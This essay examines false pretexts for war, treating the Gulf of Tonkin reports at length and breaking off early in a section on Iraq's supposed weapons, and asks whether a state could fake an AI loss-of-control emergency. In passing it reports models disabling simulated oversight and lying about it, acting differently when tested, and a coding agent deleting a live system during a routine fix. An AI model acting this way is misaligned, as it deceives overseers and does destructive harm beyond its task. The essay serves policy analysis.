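# False grounds for war and the risk of an invented AI emergency

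## What a pretext for war is, and how an AI emergency could serve as one

A pretext for war is a stated reason for using force that is not the real reason. Governments that go to war nearly always give a public reason because soldiers, voters and allies expect one. The reason is usually a danger, such as a recent attack, a weapon that is almost ready or a laboratory doing something forbidden. The United States cited a naval attack off Vietnam in 1964 and Iraqi weapons in 2003. Russia cited biological laboratories in Ukraine in 2022. Each of these claims was false, inflated or untested when the government made it.

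Since 2023, writers on AI policy have discussed another danger that might justify force, an AI system that its makers can no longer control. A state that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry could falsely claim such an emergency to justify an attack. Rules that make this harder may also slow the response to a real emergency, and the main difficulty is planning for both.

### Pretext, fabrication, inflation and error

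A pretext for war is a stated reason that hides the real motive, and the facts it cites may be true. A government that wants its neighbour's harbour might justify an invasion by pointing to the persecution of a minority there. That would be a pretext even if the persecution were real.

Three further terms describe the claim itself. A fabricated claim is about an event or threat that its makers know does not exist, as when officers shell their own border post and blame a neighbouring country. An inflated threat is a danger that officials present as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. For example, analysts write that the neighbour might have a missile in ten years, and the minister tells parliament to expect it by spring. An honest error is a false claim that its makers believe, as when a radar crew mistakes a flock of geese for bombers and the ministry announces an air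 raid.

Whether officials are lying, exaggerating or mistaken, the public hears much the same claim on the day of the announcement. The difference depends on what officials knew and believed, and the evidence for that is in classified cables and private conversations that a government may keep secret for decades. An honest mistake can also become a lie as officials pass it on. Suppose an adviser learns by evening that the radar crew saw geese, and keeps quiet. The crew made an honest error, the adviser is now party to a fabrication, and the president who repeats the story on television may still believe it, so there is no single answer to whether "the government" lied.

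Outsiders have a better chance of establishing the facts behind an accusation than the accuser's motive. They can sometimes find out whether aircraft crossed a border, or whether there is a factory where the accuser says there is one. A safeguard that depends on proving bad faith will probably come too late to stop a war, but one that checks the alleged facts might come in time.

### The law on force

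Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, in force since 1945, bars member states from threatening or using force against the territory or political independence of any state. The Charter's two exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 and action that the Security Council authorises. A government may also consent to another state using force on its territory. Consent could matter in an AI emergency, because a state that had truly lost control of a dangerous system might well want help.

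Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words literally. Others hold that an older customary right survives beside the Charter and covers an imminent attack, meaning one about to happen. They usually cite the case of the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers used the ship to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed to the American side at night, drove off the crew and set the ship on fire. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

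Webster's formula puts the burden of proof on the side that used force. The Nuremberg Tribunal relied on it after the Second World War when it rejected the German argument that the invasion of Norway had forestalled an Allied landing. The formula also distinguishes self-defence against an imminent attack, which many states accept, from preventive force against a danger expected later, which most scholars treat as aggression. Even in lawful self-defence, force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate to the attack.

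The law on honest mistakes is less settled. When an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a mistake of fact might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. The stricter reading of Article 51 requires that an attack really occurred. The more lenient reading can excuse an immediate defensive reaction if the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, judged by the information the state had at the time. The lenient rule is humane towards a radar crew that makes such a mistake, but it also helps a state that fabricates an attack, because that state controls much of the information others will use to judge whether its belief was reasonable.

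Article 51 requires a state acting in self-defence to report its measures to the Security Council immediately. The report follows the first use of force, and the Article sets no standard of evidence for the report.

The Council itself has wider powers. Under Article 39 it can find a threat to the peace even without an armed attack, and under Article 42 it can authorise military action. If a runaway AI system had attacked nobody, this would be the clearest lawful route to force without the consent of the state concerned. But Article 27(3) requires nine of the fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A party to a dispute has to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not from votes on force under Chapter VII. The United States and China, home to most of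 the leading AI developers, could therefore each veto action against itself, or a Council response to an attack it had launched on a false claim.

An accuser without the Council's approval would therefore have to present an AI emergency as grounds for self-defence, arguing that the system had already carried out something equal to an armed attack or was about to.

### What "loss of control" means

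Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer stop, correct or contain what it does. Most writers on the subject would accept roughly this definition, but they disagree about how severe and how lasting the situation must be to qualify.

The narrowest definitions of loss of control reserve the term for catastrophe or something near it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies it to general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A United States Senate bill of September 2025 has a much broader definition. According to the summary by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly in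 *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), it includes scenarios in which a system deviates from established rules, operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals that its designers did not intend.

One incident shows how far apart these definitions are. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a thirteen-hour outage. The incident looks like loss of control on a plain reading of the Senate bill, but it falls far short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

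*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three degrees of loss of control. Stix and colleagues took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a proxy for both. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, which in their scheme means human extinction. They do not claim that the boundaries are exact, but they warn that the lack of an agreed definition could encourage people to raise false alarms about events that fall well short of loss of control.

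Tkeshelashvili and colleagues approach the problem as intelligence analysts do, with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research settings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that people use, level 3 a consistent pattern of them, and level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm or signs of strategic concealment. Only at level 5 have control mechanisms failed and corrective measures stopped working, so most of the scale describes systems that people can still stop.

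*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors are doing the same. Only the active kind looks like an emergency, but a hostile government could describe a rival's heavy reliance on AI advice as proof that a machine was running the country.

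The other distinction concerns who has lost control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that it is always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level. A company may lose control of an AI agent while the government can still cut the power to the building. An accuser could then truthfully say that the company has lost control of its system and let the audience conclude that nobody can stop it. Exaggerating the threat with a true statement would probably be more tempting than inventing an incident. A state could also secretly direct an AI system to attack its neighbour's networks, and the neighbour may believe the system is out of control when it is following its owner's instructions.

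### Why the claim would be easy to make and hard to refute

A government seeking a pretext for war could cite credible evidence of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Experts disagree widely about the broader danger, with some calling loss of control implausible and others thinking human extinction possible, so a foreign minister could accurately quote eminent scientists to support the accusation.

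The same report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Anyone claiming an AI emergency that month would have had to overcome that judgement. But as AI systems advance, the judgement becomes outdated and a false alarm becomes more believable. By August, the *Singapore Consensus* recommended continuous study and monitoring of systems with frontier-level offensive cyber capabilities, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because they might power fully autonomous agents.

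The evidence that would settle the matter is mostly not public. It consists of logs (the records of what a system did), model weights (the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned) and network traffic. The accused state's firms hold the logs and weights. Bollinger and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed fourteen specialists, list twelve traces that outsiders might watch for. Some are open to anyone, such as conversations that users publish. But the researchers rate detecting a system that makes unexpected outside connections or copies itself across computers as high in value and low in feasibility, unless a regulator has access to closed data. They conclude that people using open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They could not test these ratings against a real case because nobody had confirmed one.

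Their interviewees put most faith in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, which is close to what signals intelligence agencies do. So the accuser's best evidence, if it had any, would probably come from its spies, and the accuser would have a ready excuse for not publishing it. A satellite photograph would help little, because it can show that a data centre exists and draws power but not what the machines inside are computing.

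The accused government would have to prove that the alleged danger does not exist, which would be difficult. If the system is supposed to be deceptive, good behaviour in a test proves little, since models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Shutting the system down may not settle the matter either. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that even after a hostile system is contained, dormant copies might remain on scattered devices. To answer such a suspicion, a state would have to open its networks and its firms' most valuable secrets to foreigners, possibly including the accuser. It might refuse for ordinary commercial or military reasons, but refusing would make it look guilty.

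The speed of an AI emergency adds to the risk of a pretext. Gruetzemacher notes that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor. This is sensible advice for a real catastrophe, but a fabricator would also want people to believe it, because Webster's formula requires a danger that leaves no moment for deliberation and an AI emergency seems to meet that requirement. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response includes shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. He acknowledges that containing a system spread across borders would require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. He deliberately leaves geopolitics aside, so his framework does not cover the risk of a false alarm.

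However, Gruetzemacher also suggests that many catastrophic events may be much easier to detect and verify than lesser ones. This seems right, because a system that was seizing computers on several continents would leave traces on machines that neither government owned. A false claim would be hardest to disprove if it concerned a system said to be hidden inside one country and about to escape.

As of early October 2026, no government is publicly known to have used force on the grounds that another state, or a firm inside it, had lost control of an AI system. None of the AI incidents of 2026 is known to have led to this, though covert sabotage could have gone unreported.

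### Five questions for every case

Wars that began or continued on doubtful claims differ in almost every detail, but anyone comparing them can ask the same five questions.

1. Who held the evidence? If the accuser alone held it, everyone else had to take its word. In an AI case the accused side's companies would hold much of it, which creates the opposite problem.
2. Who outside could check it? This means somebody who answered to neither government and had both the skill and the access: inspectors with agreed rights of entry, a court, a foreign laboratory, sometimes a reporter.
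3. How long did a check need? The answer may be hours for a set of radar records and months for a country full of suspected sites.
4. Did force wait for the check? Waiting costs little when the danger is imaginary and possibly a great deal when it is real, and at that moment the people deciding may not know which it is.
5. What did the accuser lose when the claim failed? Leaders can lose office, allies or money, or they can lose nothing at all, in which case the next government with a doubtful claim has little reason to hesitate.

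## 1964: the Gulf of Tonkin reports and the vote for war in Vietnam

In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson told Americans that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam. Torpedo boats did attack one destroyer on the afternoon of 2 August, but the second attack, which Johnson reported for the night of 4 August, never happened. He bombed North Vietnam in response, and within three days Congress passed a resolution that became his legal authority for the war. More than 58,000 American soldiers and, by some estimates, over two million Vietnamese civilians died in it.

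Vietnam had been divided since 1954 into a communist North and a South that the United States supported. By 1964 communist insurgents with help from the North were gaining ground in the South, but American forces had not yet openly attacked the North. Johnson faced an election in November against Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator who called him soft on communism.

Signals intelligence, meaning intercepted radio traffic and radar emissions, was the evidence that settled the matter in Washington. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does most of the American government's eavesdropping, kept nearly all of this evidence secret until 2005. The fullest account is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the NSA historian Robert Hanyok wrote for the agency's classified journal in 2001.

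### The raids, the patrol and the fight of 2 August

Two American programmes brought the destroyer *Maddox* into danger. Under Operations Plan 34A, the Defense Department planned and supplied secret raids on the North Vietnamese coast. South Vietnamese crews and some foreign mercenaries carried them out so that the United States could deny involvement. Under the Desoto programme, American destroyers sailed along the coast with a van of listening equipment aboard, to plot radar stations and record radio traffic. Hanyok found no sign that the two staffs planned missions together, except to warn the destroyers away from the raiders' areas. But the American commander in South Vietnam had asked for intelligence on the coastal defences the raiders would meet, and the admiral in charge of the Pacific ordered a Desoto patrol to collect it.

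On the night of 30–31 July, raiders shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. The *Maddox*, on a patrol commanded by Captain John Herrick, sailed close to Hon Me over the next two days. The North Vietnamese navy tracked the ship and called it "the enemy" in its messages.

On 2 August, American stations at Phu Bai in South Vietnam and San Miguel in the Philippines intercepted messages about closing with an enemy and launching torpedoes, so Herrick knew what the boats intended before they reached him. The messages also revealed confusion on the North Vietnamese side. Naval headquarters in Haiphong had written an order forbidding an attack by day, but it went out about two hours late, at almost the same moment as an order to attack. Hanyok thinks the boats' commander probably obeyed the attack order because it carried the later time stamp. According to notes by Historians Against the War, an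 association of academics, the North Vietnamese general Nguyen Dinh Voc said in 1997 that the assault had been a local commander's initiative.

At 15:05 the *Maddox* fired three warning shots at the three approaching boats, and a few minutes later it fired to hit them. The boats' torpedoes missed. Jets from the carrier *Ticonderoga* joined in, and all three boats returned home damaged, with four sailors killed on one of them. One machine-gun bullet hit the *Maddox*. That day, a White House duty officer told Johnson in a memorandum, now among the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Formerly Classified Documents from 2 Aug 4 Aug 1964*, that the captain had "returned the fire". The *Maddox* had fired first, and the administration never reported the warning shots.

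The attack had injured no Americans, and Johnson wanted to play it down. He sent a protest, the first diplomatic note from the United States to North Vietnam, and ordered the *Maddox* back to the coast with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. The raids also continued. At midnight on 3 August, boats shelled a radar station at Vinh Son, and the North Vietnamese government accused the destroyers of taking part. The American ambassador in Saigon, Maxwell Taylor, complained that a failure to respond would suggest that the United States "flinches from direct confrontation".

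### The night of 4 August

Washington was eleven hours behind the Gulf, so reports of a battle late in the evening there reached Johnson in the morning. The times below come from Hanyok, Pat Paterson's 2008 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, and White House records.

| Gulf of Tonkin | Washington | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:15 | 07:15 | Marines listening at Phu Bai warn of a possible attack on the destroyers that night |
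| 20:12 | 09:12 | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tells Johnson that unidentified vessels are appearing on the *Maddox*'s radar |
| 21:34 | 10:34 | A radar contact appears 9,800 yards east of the ships and closes at nearly 40 knots |
| 21:40 | 10:40 | Herrick reports that he has opened fire |
| 23:35 | 12:35 | The shooting ends |
| 00:00 | 13:00 | Johnson has lunch with his senior advisers, and they decide to retaliate |
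| 00:27 | 13:27 | Herrick's message doubting the attack reaches Washington |
| 01:48 | 14:48 | Herrick reports that he is sure of the original ambush |
| 02:33 | 15:33 | NSA issues a translation in which the North Vietnamese seem to report losing two ships |
| 03:08 | 16:08 | McNamara asks the Pacific commander whether there might have been no attack |
| 04:23 | 17:23 | The Pacific commander tells the Pentagon that the translation has persuaded him |
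| 10:30 | 23:30 | The first aircraft leave the *Ticonderoga* to bomb North Vietnam |
| 10:36 | 23:36 | Johnson announces the reprisal on television |

The night was stormy, with low cloud and waves of up to six feet. The *Maddox*'s long-range air-search radar and the *Turner Joy*'s fire-control radar were out of order. Contacts appeared on the screens for a few sweeps and vanished, then others appeared elsewhere. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at what seemed to be as many as thirteen boats, while both ships swerved to avoid more than two dozen supposed torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually worked out that the hard turns had caused the torpedo alarms, because the rudders reflected the noise of the ships' own propellers into the sonar. The man directing the *Maddox*'s main guns thought he had been aiming at the swell.

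The contact that started the shooting was also a poor match for a torpedo boat. It turned away at 6,200 yards, which officers took for the end of a torpedo run, but North Vietnamese crews were supposed to launch from under 1,000 yards. James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew low over the ships for more than ninety minutes, later wrote that he had seen "nothing but black sea and American firepower". However, a few sailors reported seeing a searchlight, cockpit lights or a white streak in the water.

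In his message, Herrick blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators and noted that nobody on the *Maddox* had seen a boat. He ended with "Suggest complete evaluation before any further action taken." He also asked for a daylight search for wreckage. But eighty minutes later he said he was certain there had been an ambush at the beginning, though he could not estimate how many boats had taken part.

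McNamara took the doubts seriously at first. When he telephoned the Pacific commander, Admiral Ulysses Sharp, soon after four o'clock, Sharp conceded a "slight possibility" that there had been no attack and recommended delaying the strike until they had definite news. McNamara agreed to wait but kept the crews ready. That news came in the NSA translation, which Sharp told the Pentagon "pins it down better than anything so far".

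That afternoon McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened: the searchlight, the cockpit lights, a North Vietnamese claim to have fired on two aircraft, a North Vietnamese admission of two lost boats, and Sharp's judgement. The claim and the admission both came from the translation, and Sharp's judgement relied on it, so three of the five reasons depended largely on one document.

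### How the intercepts misled

The warning from Phu Bai was based on only the opening part of an intercepted North Vietnamese message about three boats. The Marines there read the words *hanh quan* as "military operations", but the phrase can also mean a long march or a movement, which for a boat may be a voyage. The message named no target, and the Marines inferred that it was the destroyers. Navy analysts at San Miguel translated the same message as one about refuelling a damaged torpedo boat. They gave their version an ordinary priority, so it went out two hours after the shooting had stopped, though still nine hours before Johnson spoke on television.

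The Marines had also weakened their own warning at 21:40, just as Herrick opened fire, by reporting that a torpedo boat they had named as a likely attacker was about to be towed home. It was one of the boats damaged on 2 August, and the North Vietnamese navy spent much of the night trying to salvage it and another.

NSA's 15:33 translation contained worse mistakes. It quoted a North Vietnamese unit as reporting, "we sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay", where San Miguel had translated "two comrades". A linguist was unlikely to confuse the two words, since the Vietnamese for comrades is *dong chi* and the navy's messages called a boat *tau*. The translation also combined two messages. One claimed hits on American planes and mentioned the sacrifice, which fitted the fight of 2 August. The other, with its own serial number, described enemy aircraft falling into the sea. Hanyok thinks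 its senders had watched flares from American aircraft, or the destroyers' star shells, from the coast.

The timing should have revealed the mistake. The North Vietnamese had logged the message about the sacrifice at 22:42, while the destroyers were still firing. Someone had to write it, encode it by hand and relay it before then, so it probably existed in some form before the battle properly began. But NSA left both the log time and the time of interception off the translation, and readers in Washington saw only that it had arrived after the shooting ended. The *New York Times* reported in 2005 that Hanyok had found "altered intercept times" (the History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* reproduces the article's opening), but at this point his study describes an omission. He also wrote that the intelligence "was not manufactured", so accounts that have him accusing NSA of forging intercepts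 go further than he did.

Hanyok's strongest evidence against the attack of 4 August is the lack of intercepted signals. On 2 August the Americans had heard the North Vietnamese track their target, pass orders and argue over them, but on 4 August they intercepted nothing of the kind. They also picked up no emissions from the boats' radars, although the boats would have had to find two ships at night more than a hundred miles out to sea. The last accurate position of the ships that the North Vietnamese navy had sent round was over five hours old. Two days later, a North Vietnamese summary of the recent fighting described 2 August and the air strikes of 5 August but mentioned no battle in between.

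When it became clear that the boats in the warning were under repair, NSA analysts suggested that other boats had come from a base at Quang Khe. The boats at Quang Khe carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculated that they would have had to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour, 58 per cent above their top speed, to reach the place of the first contact.

In a summary of 6 August, the analysts wrote that the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought the destroyers. As further proof, they quoted a message that "Khoai had met the enemy". The original message, sent in the hours after the battle, was an instruction about what a torpedo boat should do when it met the enemy.

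The statement that NSA withheld nearly 90 per cent of the evidence is based on a chronology the agency completed on 14 October 1964. Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports from 3 to 6 August about the supposed attack. The chronology used six of them, the only ones that could suggest an aggressive intention. The other 53 included reports of salvage work, stale position reports and messages telling boats to keep away from the Americans.

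The figure does not show what McNamara had in front of him on 4 August. NSA asked its field stations for all their intercepts only on the evening of 6 August, Washington time, and many of the translations are dated two to four days after the battle. But the report of the tow, the "comrades" version and the refuelling version all existed by mid-afternoon on 4 August, and comparing those three with NSA's translation would have raised obvious questions.

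### The quarrel inside NSA

NSA published Hanyok's study in 2005 and an official answer to it the following spring. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, accepted that no attack had taken place on 4 August but denied that anyone had skewed or held back the intelligence. He thought the Marines' guess was prudent after what had happened two days earlier, since a commander would rather have a false warning than none. He said the October chronology was an internal history with a tiny circulation, while the reports had gone to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others. He explained the missing Vietnamese text of the key message by saying that NSA routinely destroyed raw intercepts. He added that Johnson knew about the confusion between boats and comrades, since Johnson mentioned it in his memoirs, and that McNamara had told senators in 1968 that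 the intercepts were not the deciding factor.

Hanyok answered in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). He found in the transcript of the 1968 hearing that a friendly senator, Stuart Symington, had spoken the words about the deciding factor and McNamara had merely agreed. He also cited a 1965 Pentagon study and a transcript of Sharp's call to show that the strike was in doubt until the "two ships" translation arrived. San Miguel's "comrades" had been part of the reason for that doubt. He produced a memorandum of 31 August 1964 proposing a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the chronology was a purely internal history. The missing papers were numbered reports that NSA normally kept, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had written in December 1967 that the original intercepts were still in storage.

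Hanyok was more convincing than Giles about the translation and the missing papers. The boats-and-comrades episode also weakens Giles's case more than it supports it. An unnamed expert told Johnson that "comrades" might mean either men or boats, when somebody could have settled the question by checking the Vietnamese text. But Giles's point about distribution is serious, and Hanyok didn't really answer it in any of the seven points of his reply. If the CIA and the Joint Chiefs had the field reports, as Giles wrote, then officials outside NSA could also have spotted the contradictions.

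### What Congress heard

On 5 August Johnson sent Congress a message, reprinted in *The Tonkin Gulf Incident* (1964), that reported "further deliberate attacks" in international waters and asked for a resolution showing national unity. The next day McNamara briefed two Senate committees in a joint session. Wayne Morse, a Democrat from Oregon, asked whether the raids on the islands might have provoked the North Vietnamese. McNamara replied that the navy had "played absolutely no part in" such operations and knew nothing of them, if there had been any. Later that day he told reporters he knew of no clashes between the two Vietnamese navies.

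McNamara did know about the raids. On 3 August he had described the boats, the islands and the thousand or so rounds fired to Johnson by telephone, and had said there was "no question but what that had bearing on" the North Vietnamese attack. The official Vietnam War Commemoration's *Aftermath of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* calls his answer to the reporters a lie. The CIA's director, John McCone, made the same connection on 4 August. In the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Johnson asks whether the North Vietnamese want a war, and McCone answers that they "are reacting defensively to our attacks on their off-shore islands".

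Both houses of Congress voted on 7 August. The House of Representatives passed the resolution by 416 votes to none after about forty minutes of debate. The Senate debated it for less than ten hours over two days and passed it by 88 to 2, with Morse and Ernest Gruening of Alaska voting against. The text supported the president in taking "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression, and in using force to help allies in the region. Its preamble stated that North Vietnam had "deliberately and repeatedly" attacked American ships, and the word "repeatedly" depended on the reported battle of 4 August.

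The administration had drafted a similar resolution in June, two months before either incident. Johnson shelved it because asking for war powers would have spoiled his image as the moderate candidate.

### Error, concealment or deceit

The mistakes made that night look honest. Tired crews with faulty radar had been warned of an attack and then seemed to find one. NSA's small crisis team was working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of its linguists were barely out of language school. One of them recalled that the analysts had not been sure which battle the key message described. They decided it was that night's because the message had come in while the destroyers were firing. Hanyok compares this decision to tossing a coin.

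NSA staff's conduct over the following weeks is harder to excuse. According to the *New York Times*, Hanyok believed that mid-level officers had distorted the evidence to cover up their earlier mistakes, and that Johnson and the top officials neither knew nor approved. In his written study, he is more cautious about motive. He judged the selection of evidence to be deliberate but found no document explaining it, and he supposed that the staff believed the attack had happened and reasoned away whatever contradicted it. People can do that without feeling that they are lying. Still, anyone who quoted an instruction for a future battle as a report of a past one was either reading carelessly or no longer cared whether the evidence was accurate.

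McNamara seems to have believed in the attack by the evening of 4 August, since he had asked the right question that afternoon and received what looked like an answer. He was reckless to accept one translation so quickly. But he deceived Congress and the public about the raids, and this mattered because senators were deciding whether the North Vietnamese had attacked without provocation. Paterson, in the U.S. Naval Institute article, accuses him of deliberately distorting the evidence about 4 August as well. The recorded calls with Sharp fit that accusation less well, at least for the day itself. By 1968, when McNamara told the Senate that the intercepts were "unimpeachable", he no longer had the excuse of haste.

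Johnson's position is less clear. He had heard Herrick's doubts secondhand and had an intercept that seemed to refute them. Within days he was joking that the "stupid sailors were just shooting at flying fish", yet he signed the resolution on 10 August and never told Congress of his doubts. The GW Hatchet's *U.S. fabricated attack justifying Vietnam War, NSA documents say* (2005) mentions a recording from a few weeks later in which McNamara also expressed doubts to him. Other officials kept quiet too. Ray Cline of the CIA said long afterwards that they had known the navy's information was "bum dope", but that Johnson did not like to deal with uncertainties.

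The report of an attack on 4 August was an honest error that officials presented as certain, and they fabricated the claim that the attack was unprovoked. The resolution comes closest to a pretext, because the administration already wanted the powers it granted, for reasons unrelated to torpedo boats, and the false report gave it an occasion to ask for them. Nobody has shown that Johnson arranged the incident.

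### How the facts came out

The journalist I. F. Stone questioned the second attack within weeks, but even secret documents repeated the official version for years. The classified history of the war that McNamara commissioned in 1967 treats both attacks as real. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b* merely calls the reason for them "puzzling".

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reopened the matter in February 1968. Its chairman, William Fulbright, had steered the resolution through the Senate but had since turned against the war. McNamara testified on 20 February, as the committee's *The Gulf of Tonkin, the 1964 Incidents* records. McNamara and the committee worked from the same October 1964 chronology, with its six reports, so the senators who doubted him could not prove their case. In 1972 NSA's deputy director privately conceded to the committee's chief of staff that the crucial intercept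 could refer to the events of 2 August. When another Senate committee asked in 1975, NSA's staff again drew on the chronology.

Congress had withdrawn its consent before it learned the facts. In June 1970 the Senate voted to repeal the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, as the Republican senator Robert Dole had proposed, and the repeal became law in January 1971. President Richard Nixon continued the war under his powers as commander-in-chief.

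In November 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if they need longer to leave safely, unless Congress authorises them to stay. Presidents have contested it ever since. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration continued bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". The law would also have done little about the false report of 1964. It recognises an attack on American forces as an emergency in which a president may act alone, and it does not require anyone to verify that the attack took place. Nor would the deadline have constrained Johnson, because Congress gave him authorisation within three days.

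Hanyok's study was available only in a classified journal for more than four years. He and other government historians asked for its release from 2002, but senior NSA officials refused. By 2003, according to an intelligence official quoted in the *New York Times*, they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence on Iraq. A spokesman said instead that the agency wanted to publish the underlying documents at the same time. The researcher Matthew Aid requested the study in 2004 and took the story to the *Times* when he learned that officials were blocking its release. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) credits his persistence for the release of more than 140 documents on 1 December 2005. Aid made the comparison with Iraq himself, telling the Associated Press (2005) that the mistake of 1964 was "just as bad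 as the WMD debacle".

### Who could have checked, and how quickly

The American government held almost all the evidence. Within the government, only NSA had the Vietnamese texts and the few linguists who could read them, and the navy had the radar plots and the witnesses. The North Vietnamese government knew where its boats had been and immediately denied the second attack, but no one in Washington would take its word.

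Nobody outside the administration could check the reports. The United States complained to the UN Security Council on 5 August, but the Council did not investigate. Congress had the constitutional authority to demand the evidence but did not use it before it voted. When Fulbright sought the evidence in 1968, he depended on the agency whose work he was examining.

The government could have checked the August reports quickly. Herrick wanted a search of the sea at first light, a few hours away, and a linguist with the original text could have settled within minutes whether it said "boats" or "comrades". Six weeks later the government did wait. On 18 September two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The Joint Chiefs prepared another reprisal but ordered a search for the next morning. Searchers found neither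 debris nor oil, and Johnson ordered no bombing. The delay did the United States no harm, and it would have done none in August, when the destroyers had left the scene undamaged and had carrier aircraft overhead.

In August 1964, Johnson chose to retaliate while the reports were still coming in, so officials spent the rest of the day looking for confirmation of the attack. McNamara hesitated for a few hours, but he stopped after the first document that seemed to confirm it.

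Johnson and his officials suffered little for the claim at the time. Johnson won the November election by a landslide, and no official is known to have lost their job over the intercepts. Doubts about the attack became public in 1968 and added to a general distrust of his government, but by then half a million Americans were in Vietnam. McNamara defended the claim in his 1995 memoirs, then said on a visit to Vietnam later that year that the attack had not happened. Johnson died in 1973, more than thirty years before NSA released the proof.

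## 2002–2003: Iraq's supposed weapons and the inspectors who looked for them

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Iraq had destroyed nearly all its stocks in the early 1990s and had no active programmes. Nobody outside the American government could check the reports from the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, but United Nations inspectors had been searching Iraq for almost sixteen weeks when this war began. They had found no evidence of the programmes and had asked for a few more months. Nearly 4,500 American and 179 British service members died in the war and occupation, and the violence killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

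Governments had good reason to suspect Iraq at first. Its ruler, Saddam Hussein, had used poison gas against Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. After an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered him to give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and inspectors discovered a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence agency had guessed. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted making some 30,000 litres of biological agents. It had secretly destroyed most of its weapons in 1991 but had no convincing records to prove it. The inspectors left in 1998, after Iraq had obstructed their work. American agencies had little evidence to work from after that, because the United States had no embassy and few informants in the country.

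In October 2002 the agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq had biological weapons, probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Such estimates usually take months, but Senator Richard Durbin had asked for this one within three weeks, as Congress was about to vote on war. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, to find out how the agencies had gone so wrong. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces in detail three of the four claims below, but not the fourth, which was British.

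### Aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of strong aluminium-alloy tubes, and they obtained samples when officials abroad seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas in tubes at very high speed to separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

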